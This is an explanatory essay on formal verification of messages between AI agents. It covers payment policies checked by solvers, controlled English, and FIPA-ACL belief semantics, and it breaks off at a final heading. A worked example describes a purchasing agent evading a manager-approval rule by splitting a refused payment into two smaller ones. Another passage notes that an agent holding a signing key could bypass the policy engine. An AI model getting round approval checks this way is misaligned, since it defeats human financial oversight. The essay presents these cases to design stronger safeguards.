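# Formal proof as a constraint on messages between AI agents, and the gap between natural language and logic

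## What a proof can and cannot establish about an agent's message

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Today it is usually a language model with access to tools. It can send an email, change a database record or order a bank transfer by issuing a structured request called a tool call. Agents also write to each other to ask for work, report results or propose plans, mostly in natural language.

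Formal verification uses mathematical proof where engineers would otherwise rely on testing. A proof covers every possible input to a program, not only the ones somebody tried. The method works on real systems. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites the operating-system kernel seL4 and verification work at Amazon's cloud business. Since the 1990s researchers have tried to extend the method to messages between agents, which is difficult because proofs work on formulas and the messages are natural-language sentences.

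### A request for money

Suppose a company has a purchasing agent that deals with suppliers and a payments agent that can move money out of the company's account. The purchasing agent writes to the payments agent: "Please pay Nordhaus 12,000 euros today for invoice 4471. The manager has approved it." What could the payments agent, or an auditor who reads the log a year later, prove about this request?

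A proof can establish who sent a message. If the purchasing agent signs its messages with a cryptographic key, anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the key signed exactly this text. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, AP2's specification for purchases made by agents, has merchants and payment firms verify such signatures on "mandates", which record what a user or an agent has authorised. AP2's design principles call for "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent from all parties", where proof means evidence for a dispute. The signature does not establish that the payment follows the company's rules or that the user wanted it. AP2 leaves out of scope how the shopping agent works out what the user wants it to do.

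A language model can write "The manager has approved it" whether or not any manager has seen the invoice, so analyzing the message cannot show whether this is true. The payments agent has to check the approval register, and can then establish that the register contains an entry. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) includes a similar rule that refunds may go only to the original payment method or to a gift card. The checking program looks up the order record because the agent's earlier tool calls may not include the order details.

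The remaining question is whether the company's rules permit the payment, given the figures in the request and the entries in the register. This is a question of logic, so a proof can help answer it once someone has rewritten the rules in formal logic.

### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose that the rule is "payments above 10,000 euros need a manager's approval". To reason about it mechanically, one needs a formal language, that is, a language whose grammar and meaning follow from explicit rules that a machine can apply. In the notation of predicate logic the rule becomes:

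∀p ( Paid(p) ∧ amount(p) > 10,000 → ∃m ( Manager(m) ∧ Approved(m, p) ) )

In words, if the company makes a payment p of more than 10,000, then some manager m approved p. The symbols have no meaning of their own, so the language needs a semantics, a rule that assigns a meaning to each expression. Here the semantics has to tie amount(p) to a figure in euros and Approved(m, p) to a register entry made before the transfer. A specification is a formal statement, like this one, of what a system must or must not do. A policy is a set of rules about which actions an agent may take, and it can be written in English or in a formal language.

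The sentence is plain business English, but translating it into logic still required decisions. Under the formula, a payment of exactly 10,000 euros needs no approval, because "above" became > and not ≥. A manager may also approve her own expenses. The formula doesn't cover payments in dollars until someone adds an exchange rate.

The purchasing agent's request is for 12,000 euros, which is more than 10,000, so the "if" part of the formula is true. If the register shows a manager's approval, the "then" part is also true and the payment may go ahead. If the register has no entry, the "then" part is false. The payment would break the rule, so the payments agent must refuse it. For a payment of 4,000 euros, the "if" part is false, and in logic that makes the formula true regardless of what the register contains.

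An ordinary program can do all of this without proving a theorem, by comparing a number with a limit and looking up a record. A policy engine is such a program that sits outside the agent and allows or blocks each action individually, according to a formal policy.

### Proving something about every payment

A proof can deal with all possible actions at once. Suppose that the policy engine works by this rule:

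allow p if amount(p) ≤ 10,000 or a manager approved p

An argument by cases proves that the engine never allows a payment that the specification forbids. Testing examples cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many possible payments. Any payment that the engine allows either is at most 10,000 or has a manager's approval. In the first case the specification requires nothing further, and in the second its requirement is met.

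In a formal language, the steps of such an argument are small enough for a program to check one by one. Such a program, called a proof checker (Lean is an example), accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated rules. The checker does not have to find the proof itself. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) compares this to a puzzle, which is much easier to check than to solve. In the paper's design, an agent must find and attach a proof for each tool call. The proof might show, for instance, that a hotel booking keeps a family's trip within 2,000 euros including fees.

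Properties of all requests can include what a policy must permit. *RAISE* (2026) gives a payment policy in Cedar, a language for access rules, and sets both "ceilings" on what the policy may permit and "floors" for what it must permit. One ceiling is that nobody may issue a payment outside business hours. One floor is that a finance manager, during business hours, must be able to pay an approved invoice from outside the company network. Without floors, a policy that blocks everything would pass every safety test.

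An SMT solver, by contrast, proves a claim by searching for a counterexample and finding none. It is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once, and Z3 is a widely used one. *Propositional Logic*, a chapter of a guide to Z3, explains that a formula is valid precisely when its negation has no solution. If the negation has a solution, that solution is a counterexample with specific numbers. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, uses Z3 to guard cryptocurrency wallets that agents operate. Each refusal includes the exact prices at which the proposed transaction would lose, say, 3,458 dollars.

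### The split payment

Suppose no manager has approved the invoice. The payments agent refuses the request for 12,000 euros, so the purchasing agent sends two requests for 6,000 instead, and both pass. The proof about the policy engine is still correct, since neither payment is above 10,000, but Nordhaus has received its 12,000 euros without any manager reviewing the invoice.

To catch this with a solver, somebody must first write down what the rule was for, perhaps that no supplier may receive more than 10,000 euros in a day without approval. Let a and b be two payments to one supplier on one day. The question for the solver is whether all of the following can hold together:

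- a > 0 and b > 0
- a ≤ 10,000 or a manager approved a
- b ≤ 10,000 or a manager approved b
- no manager approved a, and no manager approved b
- a + b > 10,000

The developers' notes on Z3 describe its default engine as a search through true-or-false assignments, combined with procedures for particular subjects such as arithmetic. Here the search has to set both approvals to false, so the two "or" lines can hold only if a and b are each at most 10,000. The arithmetic procedure then finds numbers that also fit the remaining inequalities. Any pair that fits, such as 6,000 and 6,000 or 10,000 and 1, shows a way to get around the rule.

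Keeping a running total fixes this. Let s be the sum the supplier has already received that day without approval, and let the engine allow a further unapproved payment a only if s + a ≤ 10,000. A counterexample would now need s + a to be both at most 10,000 and more than 10,000, so the solver finds none. Since s starts each day at zero and no permitted payment takes it past the limit, the limit holds after any number of payments.

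Working payment systems make this distinction too. In AP2's *Payment Mandate*, an "amount range" caps a single payment, while a "budget" requires the verifier to add up earlier payments. Ghosh tested his guard on 140 harmful scenarios that he designed himself, and it failed to prevent nine. All nine were slow drains of 20 to 30 trades, each acceptable on its own. A budget of $5,000 per session limited the loss to at most $4,760.

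Even a running total can fail if two requests arrive together. If s is 4,000 and two requests for 6,000 are both checked against that figure, both pass, and the supplier ends up with 16,000. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, therefore checks each request and reserves the money in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

It is easy to write a formula that limits each payment when the rule limits the total. *Soteria* (2026), a system for verified planning by agents, pairs English rules with formulas. One rule requires that gift card payments not exceed the available balance, but its formula compares each gift card payment in a booking with the balance of its card. A booking that lists the same card twice, for 60 dollars each time against a balance of 100, satisfies that formula as printed, though some other rule may exclude the duplicate.

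The idea of split payments came from whoever wrote the daily total into the question, not from the solver. The original engine fully satisfies the original formula. Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* (2025) gives a similar example with files. A user wants foo.txt and bar.txt deleted, and the specification requires only that those two files be gone afterwards. A plan that deletes every text file on the disk satisfies this specification. The plan fails verification only after someone adds that all other files must stay as they were.

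### From intention to effect

A rule about payments passes through several hands before it has any effect:

intention → sentence → formal statement → proof → enforcement → effect in the world

A finance director wants to keep large sums from leaving the company unseen, and writes a sentence saying so. A programmer or a language model turns the sentence into a formula. A proof then shows that the engine's policy satisfies the formula, the engine allows or blocks each request, and the bank moves the money. The proof covers only the step between the formula and the policy. Anyone relying on it must still assume that the sentence says what the director wants, that the formula matches the sentence, that the engine enforces the policy, and that the bank follows the engine's decisions.

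Krentsel and colleagues name several gaps that can arise in checking software that agents produce, and their scheme fits payments just as well. An "evaluation gap" exists when the checking procedure accepts something that breaks the stated requirements, and a sound proof closes it. The "requirement gap" lies between what people want and what they have written down, and the "model gap" lies between the world as the checker represents it and the world as it is. No proof closes either of these. Sometimes people have not yet formed the intention that a requirement would express. Krentsel and colleagues observe that people may realise they want human approval for refunds only after an agent has processed its first four-figure one.

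Language models now do much of the translation from sentences to formulas, and their record so far is poor. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into a language for planning problems had the right meaning. A one-line payment rule is surely easier to translate, but a mistranslation is dangerous because it does not stop the proof from going through. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), about security software that coding agents wrote and a prover checked, names "a correct proof of a wrong specification" as the remaining risk and offers human review as the defence. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, likewise says that verifiers must enforce the constraints in a mandate, but that nothing guarantees those constraints represent what the user meant.

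Enforcement depends on engineering. Every payment has to go through the engine, but an agent that holds the signing key can bypass it, a case Ghosh lists as not covered. The running program is machine code, and a proof about the source code would not reveal any errors in the compiler that produced it. Prices and contracts can also change between the check and execution, so Ghosh has the wallet test the outcome again in the same step as the transaction, and undo the transaction if the outcome falls outside the proven bounds.

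A proof cannot establish that its premises about the world are true. Ciliberto and colleagues state that their guarantees require trust in the descriptions of what the tools do. If the description of a booking tool caps all charges at the stated amount and the hotel adds a fee anyway, the proof is still valid, but the family is over budget. The payments agent similarly depends on its register, which may well contain an approval that a manager clicked through without reading.

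### Form, order, permission and meaning

"Verifying a message" can refer to four quite different things, and they call for different evidence.

Form is the easiest property to check. A message is well formed if it has the parts that its format requires, each of the right type, and a program can check this from the message alone. In A2A, a protocol that Google published in 2025 for delegating work between agents, messages consist of parts that hold text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The purchasing agent's request fits into a text part, but so does any other text.

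Checking order requires the history of the exchange. In A2A, an agent gets an error if it sends a status update before the task the update belongs to. *Soteria* has a rule that a flight search with a matching route must come before a booking. For the payments agent, the approval must come before the transfer.

Whether the resulting action is allowed depends on a policy and on facts outside the conversation, as with the 10,000-euro rule and the register.

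The remaining question, and the hardest to get evidence on, is whether sender and receiver mean the same thing. Ghumare notes that an agent in A2A cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The two sides can agree on a format and still read it differently. AP2 defines the upper limit of an amount range as a whole number of cents, yet the example in its documentation gives 100.50, presumably meaning a hundred dollars and fifty cents. The example for a budget is 1000.00, with no unit beyond "USD", while the payments to be added up are in cents, so the budget could be read as a thousand dollars or as ten. AP2 does require anyone who adds a new type of constraint to supply the algorithm for evaluating it along with the schema, which helps if both sides run the same algorithm on the same units.

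If two agents interpret a message differently, checks on its form, timing and amount offer no protection. Suppose a purchasing agent writes 9000, meaning 9,000 cents (90 euros), and a payments agent reads it as 9,000 euros. The message is well formed and arrives at the right moment, and the amount is below the threshold for a manager's approval, so the supplier receives 9,000 euros.

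## Controlled English and the attempt to give every sentence one logical reading

A formula has a definite meaning because explicit rules assign it one, and nobody has written such rules for the whole of English. The logician Richard Montague thought it could be done. In *Universal grammar* (1970), he saw "no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians" and expected a single mathematical theory to cover both. He had thought otherwise in 1964, when he and Kalish wrote in a logic textbook that the systematic exploration of English would be "either extremely laborious or impossible" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics*, 2011). Even in 1970 he conceded that nobody had constructed an adequate theory of meaning for a natural language.

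If Montague was right, a mechanical procedure could turn an agent's English into formulas, and a proof checker could take over from there.

### Building a formula from the parts of a sentence

Montague's method relies on compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a compound expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how the grammar combines them. Each grammatical rule for combining two expressions therefore comes with a rule for combining their meanings.

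Take "every agent reads a file". The noun "agent" stands for a set, namely all the agents. The word "every" is harder, because it does not stand for any object or set of objects. In the modernised version of the method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through, "every" stands for a relation between two properties P and Q, which holds when everything that has P also has Q. The symbol λ marks an open place for another expression to fill. The sentence then comes together like this:

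- every: λP λQ ∀x ( P(x) → Q(x) )
- every agent: λQ ∀x ( Agent(x) → Q(x) )
- reads a file: λx ∃y ( File(y) ∧ Reads(x, y) )
- every agent reads a file: ∀x ( Agent(x) → ∃y ( File(y) ∧ Reads(x, y) ) )

In words, for each agent there is some file that it reads, and different agents may read different files.

English speakers can also use the sentence to mean that all agents read the same file. Montague obtained this reading by building the sentence in another order. He would start from "every agent reads it", with "it" as a placeholder y, and put in "a file" at the end:

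∃y ( File(y) ∧ ∀x ( Agent(x) → Reads(x, y) ) )

The two formulas differ in quantifier scope, meaning how much of the formula "every" and "a" each govern. Suppose a security officer writes the sentence as a rule, intending all agents to read the company's security instructions. Three agents that each open a different log file comply with the formula that begins with ∀, although there is no file that all three have read.

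The ambiguity comes from how the words in the sentence fit together, since none of them has two meanings. Linguists call this structural ambiguity, as distinct from lexical ambiguity, in which a single word, such as "bank", has several meanings.

When one reading implies the other, assuming only the weaker formula avoids the choice. For example, if all the agents read the same file, then each agent reads some file. But sometimes neither reading implies the other. "Every agent reads exactly one file" can mean that each agent reads one file and no others, or that exactly one file is read by every agent. Montague's method supplies a formula for each reading, but someone still has to choose between them before a proof can start.

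### One rule with eight readings

Now suppose a company gives its agents this rule: "Agents may not share customer files with partners unless legal has approved them." Most employees would think it clear. To write it in logic, let May(a, f, q, t) mean that agent a may share customer file f with partner q at time t, and let Approves(x, s) mean that the legal department approves x at time s. One reading, for all a, f, q and t, is:

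May(a, f, q, t) → ∃s ( s < t ∧ Approves(f, s) )

An agent may share a file only if the legal department approved that file beforehand.

But "them" could also refer to the partners, in which case Approves(q, s) replaces Approves(f, s). Suppose the legal department has approved a partner called Velda but has never seen the file of a customer called Brandt, and an agent tries to send Brandt's file to Velda. The approval lifts the ban if "them" means the partners, but the agent must not send the file if "them" means the files. The legal department may well want to approve each combination of file and partner instead, a rule that neither meaning of "them" produces.

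The readings can also differ in timing. Without the condition s < t, an approval counts whenever it comes. If the legal department approves the Brandt file on 5 March, two days after the agent sent it, an auditor who ignores the order of events will find nothing wrong. A policy engine could not enforce this version, because it would have to allow or block the sending on 3 March, before anyone could know whether the legal department would approve the file. The tense of "has approved" points strongly to approval before the act, so people rarely notice the other reading, but a translation that drops the tense produces it.

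"Unless" is the least obvious difficulty. The formula above states a ban and a condition that lifts it, and it never gives anyone permission. On a stronger reading, approval also grants permission:

∃s ( s < t ∧ Approves(f, s) ) → May(a, f, q, t)

Suppose the legal department approved the Brandt file in February, and the engine blocks everything that no rule permits. The engine blocks the transfer under the weaker reading, because nothing permits it, but allows it under the stronger one. If the company also forbids sending customer files abroad, and Velda is abroad, the stronger reading contradicts that ban but the weaker one does not.

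"Them", "has approved" and "unless" each have two meanings, so the sentence could correspond to eight formulas. A proof about any of these formulas would be equally valid.

### Attempto Controlled English

A controlled language deals with ambiguity by allowing only part of English and fixing the meaning of that part. Attempto Controlled English (ACE), developed by researchers at the University of Zurich, is one of the best-documented examples. According to Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules*, each ACE sentence has only one meaning, though someone reading it as ordinary English may find many.

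The grammar comes first. By the rules in Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Syntax Report*, the customer-files sentence is not ACE. A common noun needs a word such as "a", "every" or "some" in front of it, so "agents" cannot begin a sentence alone. The fixed list of function words does not include "unless", and the grammar has no perfect tense for "has approved". The author has to rewrite the rule, and has to make some of the missing decisions in doing so. One version is:

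If an agent shares a customer-file with a partner then Legal approves the customer-file.

The capital letter makes "Legal" a proper name, and the hyphen makes "customer-file" a single noun.

The interpretation rules then determine how the words in a permitted sentence relate. Quantifiers take scope in the order they appear, so "Every agent reads a file" always allows different files for different agents. An author who means a single file writes "There is a file that every agent reads." A prepositional phrase always modifies the verb, so "A customer enters a card with a code" means that the customer uses the code to enter the card. An author who means that the code is on the card has to write "a card that carries a code".

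Commas also affect the reading. "And" binds more tightly than "or", but a comma before "and" reverses this. In the condition "if an agent has a token or has a password and has a permit", a token alone is enough. With a comma after "password", the agent always needs the permit.

A pronoun refers to the most recent accessible noun phrase that agrees with it in gender and number and is not the subject of the same verb. "Accessible" excludes, for instance, things that an earlier sentence mentions only under a negation: after "John does not enter a card", the author cannot continue with "It is correct", because there may be no card. Now suppose someone keeps the plural pronoun of the original rule:

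If some agents share some customer-files with some partners then Legal approves them.

The most recent plural noun phrase is "some partners", so "them" refers to the partners. The sentence has exactly one reading, which may not be the one the writer intended.

Authors also have to unlearn some ordinary English. In ACE, "A cat is an animal" means that at least one cat is an animal. By the same rule, "A payment needs an approval" would be true if just one payment needed an approval. A finance director who wants a general rule must write "every payment". The mistake is easy to miss because the sentence with "a" looks normal.

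### From controlled English to logic

The parser translates an ACE text into a discourse representation structure, which is a list of the things under discussion and a list of conditions on them. Linguists introduced these structures because Montague had treated sentences in isolation, but pronouns often refer to something in an earlier sentence. The purchasing agent used such a pronoun in its message about Nordhaus when it asked for a payment and then added, "The manager has approved it."

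Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn (2009), in *Discourse Representation Structures for ACE 6.5*, describe the notation through a long series of examples. Following their scheme, and leaving out the details of number and measurement, the rule about customer files becomes an if-part and a then-part:

- if: object(A, agent), object(B, customer-file), object(C, partner), predicate(D, share, A, B), modifier_pp(D, with, C)
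- then: predicate(E, approve, named(Legal), B)

The letter B occurs in both parts, which records that the approval concerns the very file that the agent shares. D stands for the act of sharing, and the phrase "with a partner" attaches to D and not to the file. Variables in an if-part range over everything of their kind, while all others only require that something exists. The structure therefore corresponds to a formula of first-order logic, here with the acts D and E folded into the verbs:

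∀a ∀f ∀q ( Agent(a) ∧ CustomerFile(f) ∧ Partner(q) ∧ Shares(a, f, q) → Approves(Legal, f) )

A theorem prover can work with this formula, but the formula contains no times. An approval on 5 March satisfies it even if the agent sent the file on 3 March. ACE has variables and numerical comparisons, so an author who notices the problem can write the times in:

If an agent shares a customer-file with a partner at a time X then Legal approves the customer-file at a time Y and Y < X.

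The formula also expresses only the ban. To grant permission, the policy writer would need a sentence such as "If Legal approves a customer-file then every agent may share the customer-file with every partner." The grammar accepts "may", and the parser puts a MAY label on that part of the structure, but Fuchs and colleagues state that they define no general semantics for "may" or "should", because the interpretation depends on the domain. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to prove things about company policies, since most consist of permissions and prohibitions. Before a prover can draw any conclusion from the label, someone must add logical rules for "may", such as a rule that an agent never does what it may not do.

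Finally, the parser produces a paraphrase in ACE showing its substitutions and interpretations, which the author can accept or change by rewriting the text. Someone who wrote "Legal approves them" and meant the files can then see that the parser linked "them" to the partners. The check depends on the author comparing the paraphrase with the rule's purpose. It also catches only structural misreadings, since a paraphrase that repeats the word "customer-file" cannot show that the author and the reader have different files in mind.

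### "Customer" and "harmful"

In the structure above, "customer-file" is a label in a slot. The lexicon has to list it as a countable noun and give its plural. Users can add words to the lexicon, and the parser would handle a nonsense word just as well. If the sales department counts people on a free trial as customers and the accounts department does not, agents in the two departments can have the same formula and still treat the same file differently.

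Definitions can narrow the gap. An author could add "Every customer is a person who pays a subscription", which excludes people on a free trial. Montague used a similar device, called a meaning postulate, to restrict how a word like "find" could relate to other things. But each definition introduces new words, such as "pays" and "subscription", and the chain of definitions has to end in something a program can look up or calculate. Finding out whether two agents apply a word to the same cases requires testing.

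"No agent sends a harmful message" is a grammatical ACE sentence. The parser turns "harmful" into a property of the message, and a prover could show that a policy engine never lets through a message with that property. The proof would be correct even if nobody had decided which messages are harmful. In practice, another program, perhaps a language model, would have to label each message first, and the guarantee would be only as reliable as the labels.

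### Languages built for precision

Some designers have created new languages instead of restricting English. Lojban, for example, is based on predicate logic, and its grammar aims to leave no structural ambiguity. Wang and Wen (2025), in *Building a Unified AI-Centric Language System*, consider it well suited to machine parsing in theory, but note that its community is small and that little text exists in it. An author writing the customer-files rule in Lojban would still have to decide who counts as a customer.

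In *How Should We Talk to AIs?* (2015), Wolfram argued that AI systems should talk to each other in a symbolic programming language, and proposed the Wolfram Language, which he has spent decades building. AI systems could not copy their internal representations to one another, he reasoned, because systems with different experience represent things differently. They would need a common language, and English would be inadequate because they would keep forming concepts that people have no words for. His example is an image-recognition system that had learned names for about 10,000 everyday kinds of objects and had also found many useful distinctions that have no name. In a symbolic language, a "word" can carry its own definition or a collection of examples.

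Wolfram also saw an advantage in a program running the same way for every recipient, whereas each listener has to interpret a sentence separately. That would help with units and calculations, for example by preventing confusion between 9,000 cents and 9,000 euros. But he admitted that such a language needed much more work before it could represent actions, processes, beliefs and mental states, and the customer-files rule is about the actions of sharing and approving. So far, agents have mostly kept to English, probably because language models learned from it and the people who supervise the agents can read it.

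### How much of the ambiguity can engineers remove?

A single company has a fairly good chance of giving the ACE rule one reading. Its sales system lists the customers, and its legal department can keep a register of approvals. A programmer can link "customer" to the list and "approves" to the register, so that each word in the rule refers to definite entries. If the staff agree on those records and learn ACE's conventions, only one of the eight readings remains.

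Philosophers of language have long doubted that this could work for language in general, because what people mean depends on the situation in which they speak. Stokhof (2018) discusses an intermediate view, that formal methods might capture the syntax of natural languages but not their semantics or pragmatics (how people use sentences in context). ACE is some evidence for this view, because its rules resolve scope, attachment and reference but don't define what the words mean.

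Formal semanticists can handle context by listing the things that a sentence's truth depends on. Montague suggested adding the speaker to this list, alongside the time, because whether "I am happy" is true depends on who says it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fixed list of parameters like this as quite standard today. Such a list works well for messages between agents. A signature identifies the sender, a timestamp gives "today" a date, and a department code could separate the two meanings of "customer". But parameters help only where somebody has foreseen what the meaning depends on. Later accounts of how people use statements in conversation needed much more, including models of the speakers' perspectives.

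No designer can fully define "harmful" in advance, because whether information does harm depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they will do next. A table of lethal drug doses, for example, is routine for a pharmacist and dangerous for a patient in despair. The engineers therefore seem to have the better case for rules about files, partners and approvals, which leave records, and their opponents for rules that call for judgement. Many of the rules that people most want AI agents to follow are of the second kind.

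### Rewriting by language model

Few employees will learn the scope rules of ACE, and agents write ordinary English, so a language model could do the rewriting. Wang and Wen propose doing this on a large scale by translating training data from natural languages into a new unambiguous language, training a model on the result, and then translating every request into that language and every answer back. They expect shorter texts and smaller models, but they have not tried it. They suggest training two models of equal size, one on a toy language and one on English, and comparing their speed, memory use and accuracy. This comparison would not measure whether the translation from English preserved the meaning.

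In their own example, "I saw the man with the telescope", a translator into an unambiguous language has to decide who has the telescope. With the customer-files rule, a language model would have to replace "unless", "has approved" and "them" with wording that ACE allows. The ACE parser would reject a sentence outside the grammar, so the model could not simply copy the ambiguous wording. But the parser would accept either a rule about approved files or a rule about approved partners. A person in the legal department could read the paraphrase and pick the right one. Such a review is practical for a company policy that changes twice a year, but not for agents that exchange thousands of messages a day.

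## KQML and FIPA-ACL, where a message is defined by what the sender believes

Designers of agent languages in the 1990s had their agents write in a formal language, so there was no English to translate. Each message carried a formula and a label, such as "inform" or "request", that was defined in logic. In principle, anyone could prove whether an agent was using the label correctly. But the definitions referred to what the agent believed, and nobody had a general method for finding out what a program believes.

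### Messages as actions

The labels come from speech-act theory, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle set out in the 1960s. Its central idea is that people act by speaking, for example by making a promise ("I will pay you on Friday") or a request ("Please pay Nordhaus"). Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, distinguish the type of act from the effect the speaker hopes for. Someone who says the door is open is informing the listener, but whether the listener believes it depends on what he thinks of the speaker.

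In ordinary speech, the listener has to work out what type of act the speaker intends. "Invoice 4471 is still open" could be a report or a reminder to pay. Agent languages remove this uncertainty with a performative, a part of the message that identifies the type of act.

The first practical language of this sort was the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), which came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a research project. An agent uses KQML's "tell" to change what the receiver believes, and "achieve" to change the receiver's goals. KQML was followed by FIPA-ACL, the agent communication language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities that had 56 members in 2002. FIPA's *Communicative Act Library Specification* (2002) defines 22 performatives. An agent has to support only one of them, "not-understood", but it must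 follow FIPA's definition of any other that it uses.

In FIPA-ACL, the purchasing agent could report the manager's approval like this:

```
(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name purchasing)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name payments))
  :content "((approved manager invoice4471))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology company-payments
  :in-reply-to query17)
```

The performative comes first, followed by the sender and the receiver. The content is a formula in which the relation "approved" holds between the manager and invoice 4471. The next two lines identify the formula's logical language and the vocabulary its words come from. FIPA notes that a message is incomplete without these two lines, unless the agents know what they would contain some other way. The last line links the message to an earlier question. As with "customer" in a controlled-English rule, only statistical tests of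 meaning could show whether both agents apply "approved" to the same cases.

### What the sender of "inform" must believe

FIPA's definition of "inform" has three parts:

- act: ⟨i, inform(j, φ)⟩
- FP: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- RE: Bⱼφ

Here i is the sender, j is the receiver and φ is the content, a statement that is true or false. FP stands for "feasibility preconditions", the conditions for performing the act, and RE for "rational effect", the reason for performing it. Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Uᵢφ means that i is uncertain about φ but thinks it more likely than not. Bifⱼφ is short for Bⱼφ ∨ Bⱼ¬φ, meaning that j believes either φ or its negation. Similarly, Uifⱼφ is short for Uⱼφ ∨ Uⱼ¬φ.

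In words, the sender must believe φ and must not believe that the receiver already has a firm or tentative view on φ. The intended effect is that the receiver believes φ.

The purchasing agent doesn't have to find out what the payments agent thinks, because having no idea meets the second condition. It must use "confirm" instead if it believes that the payments agent already leans towards thinking that the manager approved, and "disconfirm" if it believes that the payments agent wrongly thinks no manager approved. FIPA chose the conditions so that only one of these acts fits each situation. One awkward result is that an agent cannot use "inform" to restate an agreed price for the record, because it believes that the other side already knows the price.

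FIPA does not guarantee the effect. A receiver may conclude that the sender believes φ and wants the receiver to believe it too. Whether the receiver then believes φ depends on how much it trusts the sender.

KQML's "tell" has a slightly different aim. In a 1994 definition by Labrou and Finin, which Vieira and colleagues reproduce, the sender must believe the content and know that the receiver wants to know whether the sender believes it. Afterwards the receiver knows what the sender believes. Unlike an "inform", a "tell" can therefore succeed without changing the receiver's own opinion about the invoice.

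FIPA's logic also gives the symbol B a technical meaning, in which an agent believes whatever is true in every situation it considers possible. If "the manager approved" and "if the manager approved, the payment may go ahead" are both true in all those situations, then so is "the payment may go ahead". An agent therefore believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, however long the derivation, which real programs do not come close to doing.

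Programmers could use the performatives without thinking about their formal definitions. JADE, a software platform for building FIPA agents, did not explicitly take the meaning of FIPA-ACL messages into account, according to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*. The add-on prevents errors such as sending an "inform" whose content is an action instead of a proposition. This check is useful, but an agent could pass it and still lie about the invoice.

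### Wooldridge's verifiability problem

Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked whether an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to the semantics of the language it uses. The answer matters to anyone who connects a payments agent to other companies' agents. When a supplier's agent "informs" the payments agent that the goods have left the warehouse, the payments agent may conclude, under FIPA's definition, that the supplier's agent believes this. If the supplier's programmer chose "inform" without considering that definition, the conclusion is unfounded.

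Wooldridge treated conformance as a problem of program verification. The preconditions of a performative are a specification, and the sender's program must satisfy it whenever it sends the message. His framework has these components:

- a program for each agent
- the set of local states that each program can be in
- a communication language for the messages
- a semantic language for the conditions on those messages
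- rules of interpretation that connect the other parts

An unsigned online summary of *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* counts 2n + 4 components for n agents. The idea fits into one line. Let T(π, s) be a formula of the semantic language that describes program π in state s, and let C(m) be the condition on anyone who sends message m. Then π may send m in state s only if

T(π, s) ⊨ C(m)

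The symbol ⊨ means that C(m) is true in every case where T(π, s) is true. If m is an "inform", C(m) includes Bᵢφ. The observer needs a way to write down T(π, s) from the program text and a way to test whether C(m) follows from it, but both are missing for FIPA-ACL.

### No link from program states to beliefs

Say the purchasing agent's program has a variable a, currently set to 1. One programmer might interpret a = 1 as "the agent believes that a manager approved the invoice", and another as "the agent believes that a manager opened the invoice". The program runs identically under both interpretations, so the observer cannot tell which belief to put into T(π, s). Wooldridge (1999) wrote in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* that nobody understood how to attribute to programs mental states of the kind FIPA uses.

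Vieira and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with old software wrapped in an agent so that it can exchange KQML or FIPA messages. For example, a stock-keeping system from the 1980s could be said to believe that 40 pumps are in stock when its database contains that number, or only after a warehouse count confirms it. Without a definition of when the system believes something, no one can prove that its messages are sincere.

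### The cost of the logical check

Even if the designers agreed on a definition of belief, for instance that a program believes exactly the formulas in a certain file, the observer would still have to test whether one formula follows from others. How hard this is depends on the logic.

The simpler of Wooldridge's two example frameworks uses classical propositional logic, which has "and", "or" and "not" but no quantifiers. Let a stand for "the manager approved" and b for "her deputy approved". An agent whose state corresponds to the formulas a ∨ b and ¬b wants to send the message a. Both formulas are true in only one of the four possible cases, where a is true and b is false. So a follows, and the agent may send the message.

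With n basic statements there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 statements. The problem is co-NP-complete, according to the unsigned summary. If the message does not follow, a single combination is enough to show it, and anyone can check that combination quickly. But nobody has found a method that avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Solvers such as Z3 face the same problem when they look for counterexamples, but they often run much faster than the worst case.

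Wooldridge's other framework adds a knowledge operator defined by the program's states. According to the summary, the check for this framework is also co-NP-complete, and both frameworks are verifiable. That is correct if "verifiable" means that some procedure always reaches an answer. The summary also mentions a stricter standard, that the procedure should run in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length). No known method for co-NP-complete problems meets that standard.

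FIPA's semantic language is far richer, with quantifiers and operators for belief, uncertainty and intention. Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is valid. FIPA's language contains first-order logic, so the general check is undecidable. A prover may still succeed with some messages, but it may run forever on others.

Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. The general check would have remained undecidable even if FIPA had defined belief as the contents of a file. Restricting its logic to propositions would have made the check possible, but observers would still not have known which propositions a program believes.

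Huget and Wooldridge (2004) dealt with both by restricting the agents. They used model checking, in which a program tests whether a system with finitely many states satisfies a specification. They wrote their agents in a version of MABLE, a programming language in which agents have explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The stock-keeping system from the 1980s would have to be rewritten before the method could apply to it.

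### Knowledge defined by the states of programs

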